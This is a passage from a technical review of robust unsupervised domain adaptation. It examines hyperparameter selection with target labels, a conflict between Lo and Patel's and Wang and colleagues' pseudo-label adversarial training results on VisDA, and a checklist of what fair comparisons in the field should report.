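Wang and colleagues chose every method's settings using labelled target images, which unsupervised adaptation normally does not provide. On Office-Home, they set aside 20% of the target domain for this, an average of about 775 labelled images, or twelve per class. Anyone who had these images could also train on them.

Using labelled target images to choose a model's settings can raise its accuracy substantially. Suppose the target accuracies of 20 models with different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best model will be about 9 points above the average on the validation images, and almost as far above it on new images if the validation set is large. Someone choosing blindly could expect only the average. Giving every method the same labels makes a comparison fairer, but a method that is sensitive to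 its settings still gains more from the choice than a stable one does.

Without target labels, a developer can check source accuracy or use reverse validation. Both can miss a classifier that has swapped the target classes, though they may still work well in ordinary cases. Yang and colleagues tested five values of TAROT's alignment weight on two tasks, and choosing the value by robust accuracy on the source would have lost little or no accuracy on the target. On DomainNet's task from clip art to photographs, the best weight for the source was also the best for the target. On VisDA, the best weight for the source gave 37.9% on the target, 0.8 points below the best of the five. These results cover one setting of one method, so choosing many settings without target labels could lose much more accuracy.

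### The conflict over pseudo-labels

For adversarial training on pseudo-labels, Lo and Patel report a clean accuracy of 33.1% on VisDA, while Wang and colleagues report 77.7%. Wang and colleagues' figure averages both directions of adaptation, but this probably doesn't explain the conflict, because their results were also higher on photographs alone. There, at a similar ε, their baseline scored 57.5% under AutoAttack, while Lo and Patel's scored 27.1% under FGSM, a much weaker attack.

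The two methods minimise different losses. With x_S for a source image, x̃_T for a perturbed target image, ŷ for its pseudo-label and A for the alignment loss, they are

- Lo and Patel: L(f(x_S), y_S) + L(f(x̃_T), ŷ) + A(x_S, x̃_T)
- Wang and colleagues: L(f(x̃_T), ŷ).

Lo and Patel's network therefore has to classify source examples and align perturbed target features with source features while it learns the pseudo-labels. Two other experiments suggest that these extra tasks, though an obvious possible cause, don't fully explain the disagreement.

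Lo and Patel's consistency variant keeps the same source and alignment terms and replaces only the pseudo-label term, using a comparison between clean and perturbed predictions instead. Its clean accuracy was 67.1%, so aligning perturbed target images does not by itself ruin a network's accuracy on clean images.

The other is Wang and colleagues' divergence-aware adversarial training. Its clean-source variant combines the same three kinds of loss as Lo and Patel's pseudo-label method, and it reached 78.4% on VisDA. But its perturbations also raise domain divergence, and its pseudo-labels can improve during training. Even with fixed pseudo-labels, it had 79.3% clean accuracy on Photo→Sketch, so combining the three losses can evidently work.

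Lo and Patel blame errors in the pseudo-labels but did not test this. If about 73% of the pseudo-labels were correct, as with the undefended DANN's predictions, a model with 33.1% accuracy must disagree with the pseudo-labels it was trained on for at least 40% of the images. The model therefore failed to learn its training labels, whether or not they were correct, at least on clean images.

The remaining explanations are all inferred. Wang and colleagues started from an adapted DANN, froze the batch normalisation layers, chose settings with target labels and trained with five-step PGD instead of FGSM. Batch normalisation deserves particular attention because Lo and Patel's pseudo-label loss uses no clean target images, which may have left the layers poorly suited to the clean test photographs. Running Lo and Patel's code with frozen layers, and then starting from an adapted DANN, would show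 whether either change prevents the collapse.

### What a fair comparison should report

These cases suggest a minimum that papers on robust adaptation should report:

- The value of ε on the 0–255 scale, separately for training and testing, with results for at least one model at several test sizes.
- The attack's loss, labels, step size and number of steps, and the network that supplied its gradients.
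- AutoAttack results for the final network, along with the score of an undefended network under the same attack.
- Results for each task and direction, the number of test images, and whether robust training used those images.
- The network architecture, its starting weights and the treatment of batch normalisation.
- The number of settings tried for each method, and every use of target labels in choosing among them or in deciding when to stop.
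- The variation between repeated runs.
- The origin of every competitor's score, with copied figures kept apart unless the original test matches.
- A baseline that trains adversarially on fixed pseudo-labels from the same starting weights.
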